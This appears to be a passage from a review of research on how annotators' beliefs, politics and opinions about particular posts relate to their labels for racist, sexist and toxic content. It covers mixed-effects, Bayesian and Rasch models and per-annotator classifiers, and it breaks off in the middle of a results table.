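A high alpha indicates that people answer the statements consistently, but the statements could still measure something other than the intended belief. To test validity, researchers compare the scores with measures that should be related to them. For example, *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of the Prejudice Against Immigrants Scale (PAIS)* also measured social dominance orientation, a known predictor of ethnic prejudice.

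The last step is to relate the scores to the ratings. If all annotators rated the same items, researchers can correlate annotators' scores with their average ratings. If annotators rated different items, or different numbers of them, a mixed-effects model with a random intercept for each annotator is more suitable.

### Beliefs about race and ratings of racist posts

Sap and colleagues recruited 641 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Its workers are mostly white and liberal, so the researchers used a preliminary survey to find Black and conservative ones. The final group was 13% Black and 85% white, and 29% conservative and 59% liberal. All participants rated the same 15 posts: five that were anti-Black, five harmless ones in African-American English, and five that contained swear words but attacked nobody.

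For each post, the annotators rated how offensive it seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the first two answers into one offensiveness score, which therefore mixes the annotator's own view with a guess about other people's. The racism ratings contain only the annotator's own view. After rating the posts, everyone completed seven attitude scales. Their correlations with the average rating of the five anti-Black posts were:

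| Scale | Statements | Correlation with racism ratings | Correlation with offensiveness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs (racism is over, minorities demand too much) | 5 | −0.574 | −0.513 |
| Harm of hate speech (it frightens minorities and encourages discrimination) | 3 | 0.528 | 0.451 |
| Freedom of offensive speech | 5 | −0.467 | −0.394 |
| Altruism (equality and social justice as guiding principles) | 2 | 0.441 | 0.380 |
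| Empathy | 4 | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| Traditionalism (duty, self-restraint, respect for elders) | 4 | −0.237 | −0.206 |
| Language purism (correct English matters) | 4 | −0.167 | −0.154 |

More conservative annotators tended to give lower racism ratings (a correlation of −0.441). Women's racism ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher than men's. Black annotators found the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

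Racist beliefs account for 33% of the variance between annotators in their average racism rating of these five posts (the square of the correlation, 0.574²). This figure excludes differences between the posts and variation in one person's reactions to them. The share would be lower for single ratings, which contain more random error. Still, 33% is about 25 times the estimated 1.3% of the differences between annotators that Care explains in the 21-country study.

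Some of that advantage comes from the design. The five posts all concern one subject, and the researchers recruited annotators from both ends of the political spectrum, which widens the range of scores and raises correlations. The scale and the posts also overlap. One statement on the scale is that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with the first is unlikely to call the second racist, so the correlation is partly between two expressions of the same opinion. It is useful for predicting labels on similar posts, but it may be weaker for slurs or threats, which even people with high scores may condemn.

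Racist beliefs also have a correlation of 0.703 with conservative politics, so the scale might simply identify conservatives. A partial correlation tests this by estimating the relation among people with the same politics. Sap and colleagues do not report one, but their figures allow a rough calculation:

(−0.574 + 0.703 × 0.441) / √((1 − 0.703²) × (1 − 0.441²)) ≈ −0.41

Racist beliefs therefore still predict lower racism ratings among people with the same politics. The same calculation for politics, among people with equal scores for racist beliefs, gives only −0.06. In this sample, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less racist almost entirely because they scored higher for racist beliefs. This is good evidence that asking about a belief can reveal more than asking about political affiliation.

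The shares for the scales cannot be added up because the scales overlap. Racist beliefs and the perceived harm of hate speech correlate at −0.711, nearly as strongly as two measures of one attitude might.

### When the same annotators are stricter

The relation was reversed for posts in African-American English. Annotators with higher scores for racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist, although the correlation of 0.089 accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Traditionalists found the vulgar posts more offensive (0.252), as did conservatives (0.171) and language purists (0.106), while racist beliefs made no significant difference. A conservative annotator's leniency about anti-Black posts and strictness about swearing could therefore cancel out in that annotator's random intercept.

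Fifteen posts are too few to represent offensive language in general, so Sap and colleagues ran a second study with 571 posts from two existing datasets. This time 173 annotators took part, and six of them rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. To shorten the task, the researchers kept only one statement from each scale. They analysed the 3,171 ratings with a mixed-effects model, whose coefficients for the racism ratings were:

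| Annotator characteristic | Anti-Black posts (113) | African-American English posts (270) |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.185 | not significant |
| Harm of hate speech | 0.154 | not significant |
| Freedom of offensive speech | −0.138 (borderline) | 0.217 |
| Traditionalism | not significant | 0.110 (borderline) |
| Conservative politics | not significant | 0.206 |

Regression coefficients and correlations are different quantities, so the change from −0.574 to −0.185 does not measure how much the relation weakened. Some weakening was likely anyway, because a single statement contains more random error than a full scale, and a single rating contains more than an average over five posts. The anti-Black results still point the same way as before, on posts that the researchers had not picked by hand.

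The coefficients for free speech are harder to explain. Annotators who wanted offensive speech to be unrestricted tended to see less racism in anti-Black posts but more in posts written in African-American English, whereas a general reluctance to condemn speech would have made them lenient about both. Sap and colleagues note that support for unrestricted speech has recently become associated with majority and conservative identities, so annotators' answers may reflect political identity as well as principle. They suggest that some annotators associate the dialect with Black speakers and regard any reference to race as racist, but they did not test this. The annotators' race made no significant difference to their ratings of these posts in either study.

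Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores for the 571 posts with the annotators' ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who were above average on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with other annotators' ratings (p = 0.056). For posts in African-American English, the correlation with racism ratings was 0.22 higher for women than for men, and 0.14 higher for purists than for non-purists.

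The researchers infer from the first result that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as annotators who score high on racist beliefs do. Correlations are poor evidence for this because they ignore the general level of the scores. A classifier could score every post far too low and still correlate perfectly with the ratings. When annotators find nearly all the posts very racist, their ratings also vary little, which lowers their correlation with any classifier's scores. The researchers call the comparison a pilot study.

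### Attitudes to women and labels for sexism

Research on sexist posts has to deal with both hostile sexism, which is open resentment of women, and benevolent sexism, which seems favourable to women but confines them to a traditional role. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) includes a reworded version of the standard questionnaire. One of its hostile statements is that women are too quick to take offence, and one of its benevolent statements is that men should provide women with a safe environment.

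Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 43 Mechanical Turk workers in the United Kingdom relabel 1,600 posts from Gab and Reddit, with up to 23 labels per post. The annotators received written definitions of sexism and completed three scales:

- Right-wing authoritarianism (six statements) covers obedience to authority, traditional morals and harsh law enforcement.
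- Social dominance orientation (four statements) covers acceptance of inequality between groups.
- Hostile neosexism (six statements) covers the view that feminists demand too much and women exaggerate their problems.

The researchers sorted the scores into levels, such as moderate and high, and used a mixed-effects model to predict whether an annotator would label a post as sexist. The coefficients are in log-odds, where odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. Converted into probabilities for an annotator with an average baseline, they are:

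| Annotator | Coefficient | Corrected p-value | Probability of the label "sexist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with moderate scores on all scales | starting point | – | 70% |
| The same, but with high authoritarianism | +2.61 | 0.039 | 97% |
| The same, but with very high authoritarianism | +0.73 | 0.822 | 83% |
| The same, but with high social dominance | −1.71 | 0.039 | 30% |
| The same, but with high neosexism | −1.54 | 0.039 | 33% |
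| Man with moderate scores on all scales | +1.16 | 0.073 | 88% |

Annotators high in authoritarianism were therefore more likely to label posts as sexist, and those high in social dominance or neosexism were less likely to. The estimated differences are very large but imprecise, because they come from only 43 people. The 95% confidence interval for high authoritarianism runs from 0.73 to 4.49 in log-odds, so the odds of a yes could be anywhere from twice to almost 90 times as high. The starting point of 70% for annotators with moderate scores on all three scales is also hard to reconcile with the 31% of posts labelled sexist or misogynistic by majority vote, unless few annotators had such scores.

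The gender effect was significant before correction (p = 0.032). Because testing many coefficients makes a false positive more likely, Jiang and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by the p-value's rank, counting from the smallest. Gender had the fourth smallest p-value of nine, so its corrected value is 0.032 × 9 / 4, or about 0.07. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the effect is no longer significant, but that is not evidence that men and women label alike.

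The lack of a clear effect at the highest level of authoritarianism is similarly uninformative. The confidence interval, from −1.64 to 3.10, includes both zero and the estimate for the next level down. Jiang and colleagues suggest uneven group sizes as one explanation, and with 43 people spread over five levels, some groups must be very small. Using each person's numerical score instead of sorting scores into levels would have made better use of the data.

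A more basic problem is that annotators agreed on the labels barely more than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02). With so little agreement, the model mostly describes how often each person uses the sexist label, regardless of what the post contains. The study therefore does not establish that annotators high in neosexism overlook sexism that others recognise.

Careless answers may be part of the reason. Jiang and colleagues print one annotator's full questionnaire. She strongly agreed both that it is great when young people defy authority and that everyone should follow the country's leaders. She also strongly agreed that society does not need stricter laws and that it must crack down harder on troublemakers. After reverse-scoring, her answers add up to 34 out of 54, which put her in the "moderate" group, the baseline for all comparisons. Some of the published statistics are also wrong,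 such as the standard deviation of 5.19 for the social dominance answers, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7.

Knowing annotators' attitude scores did not reliably help to predict their labels either. Jiang and colleagues trained four language models to predict each annotator's labels, with and without a short description of the annotator's demographics and attitudes. The description raised FLAN-T5's average F1 score from 0.64 to 0.66, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs. Llama 3's average F1 score fell from 0.50 to 0.43.

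The second study of sexism used longer questionnaires and compared annotators with experts. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues asked 109 American Mechanical Turk workers to label tweets directed at seven public figures. Each worker first sorted 15 tweets into hate speech or not. They then received more detailed guidelines and sorted another 15 into five types of hate speech or none. Questionnaires on moral identity, personality and sexism followed. Agreement between workers was again low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.15 for the yes-or-no decision in each part. These are some of the correlations over both parts:

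| Score | Agreement with experts | Share of tweets labelled as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Moral integrity | −0.607 | 0.567 |
| Moral self | 0.384 | −0.312 |
| Benevolent sexism | −0.467 | 0.477 |
| Hostile sexism | −0.173 | 0.132 |

Moral integrity is the desire to act consistently on one's moral principles, and moral self is how closely people identify with moral values. Jiang and colleagues report the integrity result with the wrong sign, which makes it look as if people with more integrity agreed more with the experts.

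The two columns largely show the same finding. The experts had labelled 50 of the 140 tweets (36%) as hate speech, so an annotator who labelled none would have agreed with them on 64% of the tweets, and one who labelled all of them on only 36%. Anything that makes people use the label more often therefore tends to lower their agreement with the experts, even if they distinguish hateful from harmless tweets equally well.

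Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that people with high integrity find it harder to set their own values aside and follow instructions. Interviews with nine other workers give this some support. One said that she sometimes put her values first even though it got her into trouble, but most followed the instructions because requesters can refuse to pay. It is still odd that the two halves of the moral questionnaire gave opposite results. A mistake in reversing some of the statements could have caused this, so the finding on integrity needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

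The result for benevolent sexism fits the one for authoritarianism better. Jiang and colleagues attribute the extra labels of authoritarian annotators to benevolent sexism, which other studies have linked to authoritarianism. They did not measure benevolent sexism, but in the American study people who scored high on it labelled more tweets as hateful. One possible reason for the extra labels is a wish to protect women, and another is a general dislike of disorder. *Democratic Backsliding Based on Illusions* describes authoritarians as people who value social order and conformity above personal freedom, so they may object to any coarse post.

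The two studies had different results for openly hostile attitudes. In the British study, annotators who scored high on neosexism applied far fewer labels, but in the American study, hostile sexism was hardly related to labelling.

### Problems with the method

The annotators in Sap and colleagues' first study and in Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, like those in the 21-country study, answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so rating the posts may have influenced their answers. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of influence by randomly assigning 2,622 people in Germany and the United States to answer questions about free speech either before or after judging eight posts, many of them hateful. Those who judged the posts first were 8 percentage points less likely to support the public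 expression of deeply offensive opinions.

If rating the posts first shifted everyone's questionnaire answers equally, the correlations between beliefs and ratings would not change. But if the people who found the posts most offensive also changed their answers most, the order would inflate those correlations. Putting the questionnaire first could instead influence the ratings, because people may try to rate consistently with the views they have just expressed. Holding the two tasks in separate sessions would avoid most of these effects. In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain*, participants completed the attitude scales two to seven days before they saw any hate speech.

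People may also hide views that others disapprove of. Most of Sap and colleagues' annotators scored near the bottom of the scale for racist beliefs, and some may have been concealing their opinions. This would make the measured correlation between beliefs and ratings too weak if they rated posts honestly, but too strong if they also rated anti-Black posts as very racist to look tolerant.

Besides their random error, the single statements in Sap and colleagues' second study have a weakness in how they were chosen. The researchers picked the statement from each scale that correlated most highly with the ratings in the first study. This is a sensible way to predict ratings, but it favours statements that resemble the rating task over those that best represent the belief.

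Choosing a different scale would not remove these problems. Jiang and colleagues avoided the Moral Foundations Questionnaire because a 2021 review criticised its poor internal consistency, which Cronbach's alpha measures. That criticism applies to the older version, whereas Davani and colleagues used a newer one. Poor reliability also does not explain their weak result for Care, because correcting for random error raises the estimated share only slightly.

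The choice of participants limits the results too. All the studies of race and sexism used Mechanical Turk workers from the United States or the United Kingdom, and the scale for racist beliefs refers to American politics. In the British study, 18 of the 43 annotators described themselves as bisexual, many times the national share, so either the group was very unusual or some answers were false.

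None of these studies can show that a belief causes a label. Experience of discrimination, for instance, could change both a person's opinions about racism and the way they read a post. Munzert and colleagues came closer to a causal test by varying the introduction to their task. One version described civil liberties groups defending free speech, another described government plans to regulate hateful content, and a third was neutral. The free-speech version made Americans 7 percentage points more likely to want no action from the platform. But it lowered perceived hatefulness by only 2 points out of 100, and the regulation version lowered it by 3. These small effects do not rule out a larger influence of beliefs, because reading an introduction is very different from holding a belief for years.

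Attitude scores also create a privacy risk, because they record opinions on race, religion and sexual morality, and in a small group a few demographic details are enough to identify someone. Jiang and colleagues describe the annotator with the contradictory answers as a 32-year-old heterosexual Asian woman with right-wing views, and only six of their 43 annotators were Asian. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that requesters could use findings like theirs to select workers whose labels will match the experts'. Workers who expect to be selected for paid work based on their answers have a good reason to lie.

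### Newer evidence

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm some of these results and contradict others. Munzert and colleagues found that people on the political left rated posts about 6 points more hateful, out of 100, than people on the right, which matches the pattern for anti-Black posts. Hettiachchi and colleagues had found the reverse for misogynistic tweets. In the second part of their task, left-leaning workers labelled 45% of these tweets as hate speech and right-leaning workers labelled 68%. The content of the post mattered far more than politics in Munzert and colleagues' study, where calls for extreme violence scored 42 points higher than moderately discriminatory statements.

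Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, examined whether moral values affect how annotators judge particular texts even when overall strictness does not change. They asked 57 students, activists and researchers to rate YouTube comments about six celebrities in public scandals, from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). They used a moral questionnaire to divide the annotators into two groups, one of which put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. Both groups' ratings averaged 2.03, but the group that put more weight on these values was stricter about comments on the television host Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and more lenient about those on the former kickboxer Andrew Tate (1.66 against 1.78). Moral scores were not significantly related to gender or age.

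Lo and colleagues conclude that morality affects reactions to specific events, which would explain why its effect barely shows in overall averages. However, their significance tests treat each person's roughly 200 ratings as independent, a weakness shared by Pei and Jurgens' model. The group that valued loyalty and authority also had only 16 members.

The annotators of *MFTCXplain* (2025) and of the dataset in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) also completed long questionnaires before labelling, including scales for moral values and social dominance. Both papers leave the relation between scores and labels to future research. *Who and What?* finds that, of the annotator characteristics in the Kumar data, only opinions about the particular post, not general attitudes, consistently predict toxicity ratings on their own.

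## Opinions about the particular post

Joan's questionnaire score summarises her view of offensive speech in general, but not her view of the council post. She might agree that toxic comments are a serious problem and still not mind reading this one, because she regards it as ordinary abuse of politicians. Her general attitude stays the same for every item she labels, but her answers to "I am fine with seeing this" and "this should be removed" can change from post to post.

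Some beliefs matter only for certain texts. Sap and colleagues found that annotators with racist beliefs were more lenient about anti-Black posts but not about posts in African-American English. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) compares annotators' stereotypes about social groups with their labels for posts that mention those groups. Annotators applied the hate speech label about 3% more often for each extra point of competence they attributed to the group (a coefficient of 0.03). Perceived warmth made no significant difference. A stereotype about one group has little bearing on posts that don't mention that group, so its effect on an annotator's overall average will be small.

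### A survey with both kinds of question

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked annotators about their general attitudes and about each post. They had 17,280 American Mechanical Turk workers rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each annotator rated 20 comments, and five annotators rated each comment. They deliberately included many comments with the Perspective scores that had divided annotators most in a pilot study. The analysis of polarised comments used the same data.

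Before the ratings, annotators said how often toxic comments are a problem, from "not a problem" to "very frequently a problem". They then answered these questions about each comment, which stayed on the screen throughout:

- How toxic do you personally find it? (five options)
- Would you want to see this type of comment? (never, depends on the context, fine)
- Should it be allowed online? (remove it, depends on the context, allow it)

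General attitudes predicted toxicity ratings poorly. Annotators who considered toxic comments a very frequent problem had 1.125 times the odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic, compared with those who saw no problem, which would raise a rate of 25% to about 27%. How important annotators considered religion made more difference. Those who called it very important had 1.84 times the odds of those who called it unimportant, which would raise 25% to 38%. Kumar and colleagues left the two opinions about the particular comment out of this model.

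### Four datasets and a prior that removes weak effects

In *Who and What?*, Maximilian Maurer, Maximilian Linde and Gabriella Lapesa included annotators' opinions about the particular post in their analysis. They used the Kumar data, POPQUORN, D3CODE and Measuring Hate Speech, a set of social media comments rated on a three-point scale. They examined which annotator characteristics, text features and combinations of these predict a rating. The text features ranged from sentence length to counts of slurs.

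This produced from 455 possible effects in POPQUORN to 1,652 in the Kumar data. If none of the 455 were real, an ordinary regression with a 5% threshold would still find about 23 of them significant. The researchers therefore used Bayesian regression, which starts with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, and updates it with the ratings. Their "horseshoe" prior treats most effects as close to zero but allows a few to be large. It pulls weak or uncertain estimates almost to zero and barely changes strong, precise ones.

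An effect "survived" if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. Given the model and the prior, the true value has a 90% probability of lying within that interval. Every model also had random intercepts for annotators and items, which accounted for each annotator's general strictness and each comment's offensiveness.

| Dataset | Annotators after filtering | What the researchers analysed | Annotator characteristics that survived alone in every analysis |
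|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 262 | All the data | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | All the data | None |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | Two random halves of the annotators, with the same comments | Care |
| Kumar and colleagues | 10,958 | Three random subsets with different annotators and comments, about 16% of the data | Being fine with seeing the comment; wanting it removed |

In all three subsets of the Kumar data, annotators gave lower toxicity ratings to comments they were fine with seeing and higher ratings to comments they wanted removed. No demographic attribute or general attitude predicted the ratings on its own in all three subsets.

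The researchers included opinions about the post only in their analysis of the Kumar data, so the table does not show that such opinions matter more than demographics in all four datasets. The effect of Care held in both halves of the data, which makes a sampling fluke unlikely. However, the annotators in both halves came from the same panel and read the same comments, so the result may not hold for other annotators or comments. Holding in both halves also shows only that the effect is distinguishable from zero, which is compatible with the earlier estimate that Care explains about 1% of the differences between annotators.

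### Why demographic effects disappeared from POPQUORN

Pei and Jurgens had found significant differences by race, age and gender in POPQUORN, using a model with a random intercept for each comment but none for each annotator. *Who and What?* includes a repeat of their regression, without a horseshoe prior, first in the original form and then with annotator intercepts added:

| Comparison | Difference, original model | Standard error | Difference, with annotator intercepts | Standard error | p-value |
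|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | +0.18 | 0.045 | +0.19 | 0.160 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic and Asian annotators | −0.41 | 0.078 | −0.40 | 0.279 | 0.16 |
| White and Asian annotators | −0.11 | 0.038 | −0.10 | 0.135 | 0.46 |
| Non-binary people and men | −0.23 | 0.060 | −0.23 | 0.215 | 0.29 |

Adding annotator intercepts to the model hardly changed the differences between groups, but it made the standard errors about 3.6 times as large, and none of the demographic effects remained significant. With these intercepts, the model also estimates how much people within a group differ from one another. A gap between groups is then significant only if it is larger than a few unusually strict or lenient members could produce by chance. For questions about race, the sample is effectively 262 people rather than 13,036 ratings.

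By the correction formula given earlier, the increase by a factor of 3.6 implies that about 24% of the variance left after accounting for the comments lies between annotators. The original paper does not report this share, and the earlier illustration of the formula assumed 30%.

Race may still make a difference in POPQUORN. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so the true gap could be zero or more than twice the original estimate. A horseshoe prior pulls such an uncertain estimate towards zero whether or not the difference is real.

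### Effects that depend on the wording

The models also included interactions, such as one between age and the number of hateful words:

rating = baseline + a × age + h × hateful words + i × (age × hateful words)

In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment had little effect on the youngest annotators' ratings, but the effect grew with age. If, for example, one extra hateful word raised a 25-year-old's rating by 0.1 points and a 65-year-old's by 0.5, the two might agree about every comment without such words and disagree sharply about the rest. Men and women also reacted differently to comments with many proper names, such as "Trump".

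In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These differences partly cancel out when averaged over all annotators, which helps explain why age had no surviving effect on its own. In D3CODE, roughly 40% of the surviving effects combined an annotator characteristic with a count of slurs or other abusive words. One of these effects suggests that women rate comments with slurs about prostitution more harshly than men do.

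Such findings are unreliable. When D3CODE's annotators were split into two halves, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both, even though both halves rated the same comments. Egyptian annotators' distinctive reaction to abusive words, for instance, appeared in only one. The researchers attributed Hindu annotators' apparently different reaction to misspellings and slang in Measuring Hate Speech to a coincidence, because comments full of non-standard words happened to have more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. Word counts also measure meaning only roughly, so a comment that people "are likely filthy rich" scores high for words about moral defects.

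The models also have a weakness similar to the one in the original POPQUORN analysis. They include a baseline for each annotator but no random slope, which would let sensitivity to hateful words vary between annotators. If a few of the older annotators are very sensitive to such words, their individual reactions can appear in the results as an effect of age. The interactions between annotators and wording are therefore less certain than their credible intervals suggest. The researchers left out random slopes because the computation was infeasible. Even without them, the final models took 58 days of computing time.

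In the Kumar data, six interactions between annotator characteristics were retained in more than one subset, but no text feature was, either alone or in an interaction. In one interaction, the link between being fine with a comment and rating it less toxic varied with how often the annotator thought toxic comments were a problem. In another, the link between wanting a comment removed and its toxicity rating varied with how important religion was to the annotator. A third combined the annotator's view of technology's effect on society with having been the target of toxic comments. Some general attitudes therefore mattered, but only in combination with a personal experience or an opinion about the particular comment.

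### Wanting a post removed and calling it toxic

An opinion about a post may predict its toxicity rating so well because the two are almost the same judgement. The rating could also easily have influenced the opinion, because annotators in the Kumar survey rated a comment's toxicity moments before they said whether they wanted it removed, with the comment still in front of them.

Annotators distinguish between whether a comment is toxic and whether they want it hidden or removed. Of the comments they rated at least slightly toxic, only 37% were ones they were unwilling to see. Thirty percent of annotators never asked for a comment to be removed, and a tenth of these had rated at least one comment as extremely toxic.

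Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, found further differences in the same data. Women had a 33% probability of wanting a given comment removed, compared with 30% for men, but they did not find the comments more toxic. Asian annotators were the racial group most likely to want removal, at 39%, and they did not find the comments more toxic either. The questions about toxicity and removal therefore do not measure exactly the same thing.

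People can recognise offensive language without wanting it removed. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024), reported in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, which showed Americans posts about various groups and asked what the platform should do. Participants generally recognised uncivil and intolerant language as such, but only about 11% wanted to remove uncivil or intolerant posts about LGBTQ people. When the post contained a threat of violence, about 25% chose removal and another 27% chose to suspend the account.

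How far annotators separate calling a post hate speech from wanting it banned depends on their instructions. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) had 56 people judge 20 German tweets about refugees. Those without a definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. Among those who read Twitter's rule against hateful conduct, both figures were 32.6%, and the two answers differed in only 3.6% of cases. The study is small, but it suggests that reading a platform's rule, which Kumar's annotators did not do, can lead people to treat the two questions as one.

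None of this removes the circularity, because two answers can differ in frequency and still carry much the same information. Suppose Carla and Joan both rate the toxicity of five posts as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Because their values differ, Carla wants every post rated 2 or higher removed, and Joan only the post rated 4. Each woman's removal answers still follow directly from her toxicity ratings, so wanting removal would "predict" toxicity in a regression even though it influenced neither woman's ratings.

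Including such an opinion in the model can also hide other influences. Religion was among the strongest predictors in the original analysis by Kumar and colleagues but did not remain a predictor on its own in all three subsets. Perhaps religious annotators find more comments toxic and therefore want more of them removed. Once the model includes the answer about removal, religion explains little more, even if it influenced both answers. The subsets are also much smaller than the full dataset, which makes moderate effects harder to detect. The finding that only opinions about the comment remain predictors is therefore weak evidence against the influence of general attitudes. It shows that people's answers about a comment are consistent with one another, which helps predict labels but does little to explain them.

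### What a cause would require

A belief can count as a cause of the label only if it is more than the label in different words. *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently* comes closer to separating the two than the Kumar survey does. Men and women judged 400 assertions about women for hatefulness and for whether they agreed with them. Only assertions with low agreement counted as hateful. Agreeing with a claim is different from judging its tone or wanting it removed. But people may reject a claim because they find it hateful, so agreement could be a result of the judgement as well as a cause.

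Researchers would therefore have to measure the belief before annotators see the item, preferably in a separate session and without quoting the item. Stereotypes about a group suit this better than opinions about a post, because their content is more separate from the item. Researchers would also have to rule out anything that affects both the belief and the label, such as politics, personal experience or a habit of choosing extreme answers.

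Random assignment can deal with part of this problem. Pradel and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read either a merely critical post or one with a threat added. The threat raised support for some kind of action by 42 percentage points, and because assignment was random, the wording must have caused the increase. A study of beliefs could adapt this design by measuring attitudes to immigrants weeks in advance and then randomly varying whether the council post insults immigrants or some other group. If people hostile to immigrants were lenient only towards the version about immigrants, neither general strictness nor habits of scale use could explain it. Their politics still might, because researchers cannot assign beliefs at random. To isolate the effect of a belief, researchers would have to change that belief and see whether the labels changed too.

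## Inferring preferences from an annotator's past ratings

An annotator's past labels can reveal a labelling preference even if nobody knows their beliefs. Researchers have therefore estimated such preferences from ratings alone. Any project that records who gave each label has these ratings.

### A threshold for each annotator

The simplest measure of an annotator's strictness is the share of posts they flag, but it is misleading when annotators read different posts. A Rasch model, like a mixed-effects model, corrects for this by estimating each post's hatefulness and each annotator's strictness at the same time.

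Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used such a model to build the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. They had 11,143 American Mechanical Turk workers label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, on matters ranging from disrespect to genocide. The model is a "many-facet" one because each answer depends on the comment, the question and the annotator:

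log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = comment score − question difficulty − annotator threshold − step difficulty

Here p_k is the probability that the annotator chooses a certain answer, such as "strongly agree", and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder answer, "agree". The comment score is higher for more hateful comments. A question is difficult if few comments qualify for a yes, so the question about genocide is more difficult than the one about disrespect. The step difficulty is how hard it is to move up from one answer to the next. The annotator's threshold is how hateful a comment must be before that person flags it. Kennedy and colleagues call the threshold "severity", which is confusing because their most severe annotators flag the fewest comments.

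Suppose the council post has a score of 1, Carla has a threshold of −1 and Joan has a threshold of 1. With yes-or-no questions there is only one step, and its difficulty can be set to zero. When asked whether the post is insulting (difficulty 0), Carla has log-odds of 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 and Joan has log-odds of 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. Converted into probabilities, the results are:

| Question | Carla says yes | Joan says yes |
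|---|---|---|
| Is it insulting? (difficulty 0) | 88% | 50% |
| Does it call for violence? (difficulty 3) | 27% | 5% |

Carla's odds of answering yes are 7.4 times Joan's on both questions because the model holds the gap between any two annotators constant across all comments and questions.

The software estimates a threshold by working backwards from the annotator's answers. If Joan flags half of a set of equally hateful comments, and an annotator with a threshold of 0 would flag 73% of them, her log-odds of flagging a comment are 0 instead of 1, so her threshold is 1. This method requires annotators to label some of the same comments. If Joan shared no comments with anyone else, nobody could tell whether she was lenient or had read milder comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each annotator 20 comments that several others also labelled, plus six from a common reference set. *Rating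 the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gives the size of this reference set as 70 comments, each with more than 200 annotations.

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the thresholds, meaning that random error accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the estimates. The true reliability is probably lower. The model treats the ten answers about a comment as separate evidence, but an annotator who misreads a comment may get all ten wrong. The annotators also finished the task in a median of 49 minutes, so a bad mood that day would look like a lasting trait, as in the 21-country study.

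Unusually, low inter-annotator agreement does not count against the data in this approach. Kennedy and colleagues point out that annotators with very different thresholds ought to disagree. The model does, however, require each annotator to be consistent. Someone who flags a mild joke but not a call for violence fits no threshold well. The researchers used statistics measuring this kind of fit, among other checks, to remove annotators whose work seemed poor.

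Such checks can also penalise people with real preferences. If Joan is lenient about politicians and strict about insults to disabled people, no single threshold describes her, and her answers may look erratic. Real annotators do vary by target. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group. One remedy is to estimate several thresholds per person. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* fitted a separate Rasch model to the posts about each of eight social groups, giving every annotator eight scores.

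A threshold also depends on how the questions are presented, at least when the annotator is a language model. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the ten questions and placed them on the human scale. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. When the researchers reversed the question order, four models became significantly more lenient, and their odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. A similar test on people would show whether they react to the order in the same way.

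### One output or one vector per annotator

Instead of choosing the kinds of post in advance, researchers can let a classifier learn which features of a text each annotator reacts to. In 2022, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues introduced a classifier with a separate output for each annotator, which *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* describes and extends. A language model first turns the text into a list of numbers, its features, which are the same for everyone. Each annotator then has their own final layer:

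annotator's score = baseline + weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

The baseline represents how strict an annotator is in general, and the weights represent how they react to particular kinds of text. If one feature were high for insults to politicians, Joan's weight for it would be low. In practice, the features rarely have such a clear meaning.

A second design represents each annotator by a vector, a short list of numbers that the classifier combines with the text. Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues (2022), in *What if Ground Truth is Subjective?*, compared several versions on three datasets. These are the results for Measuring Hate Speech, in which annotators had labelled 17 comments on average, and for a set of Wikipedia discussion comments, with an average of 337 labels per annotator:

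| Information about the annotator | Hate speech ratings: variance explained | Wikipedia: F1 for "aggressive" |
|---|---|---|
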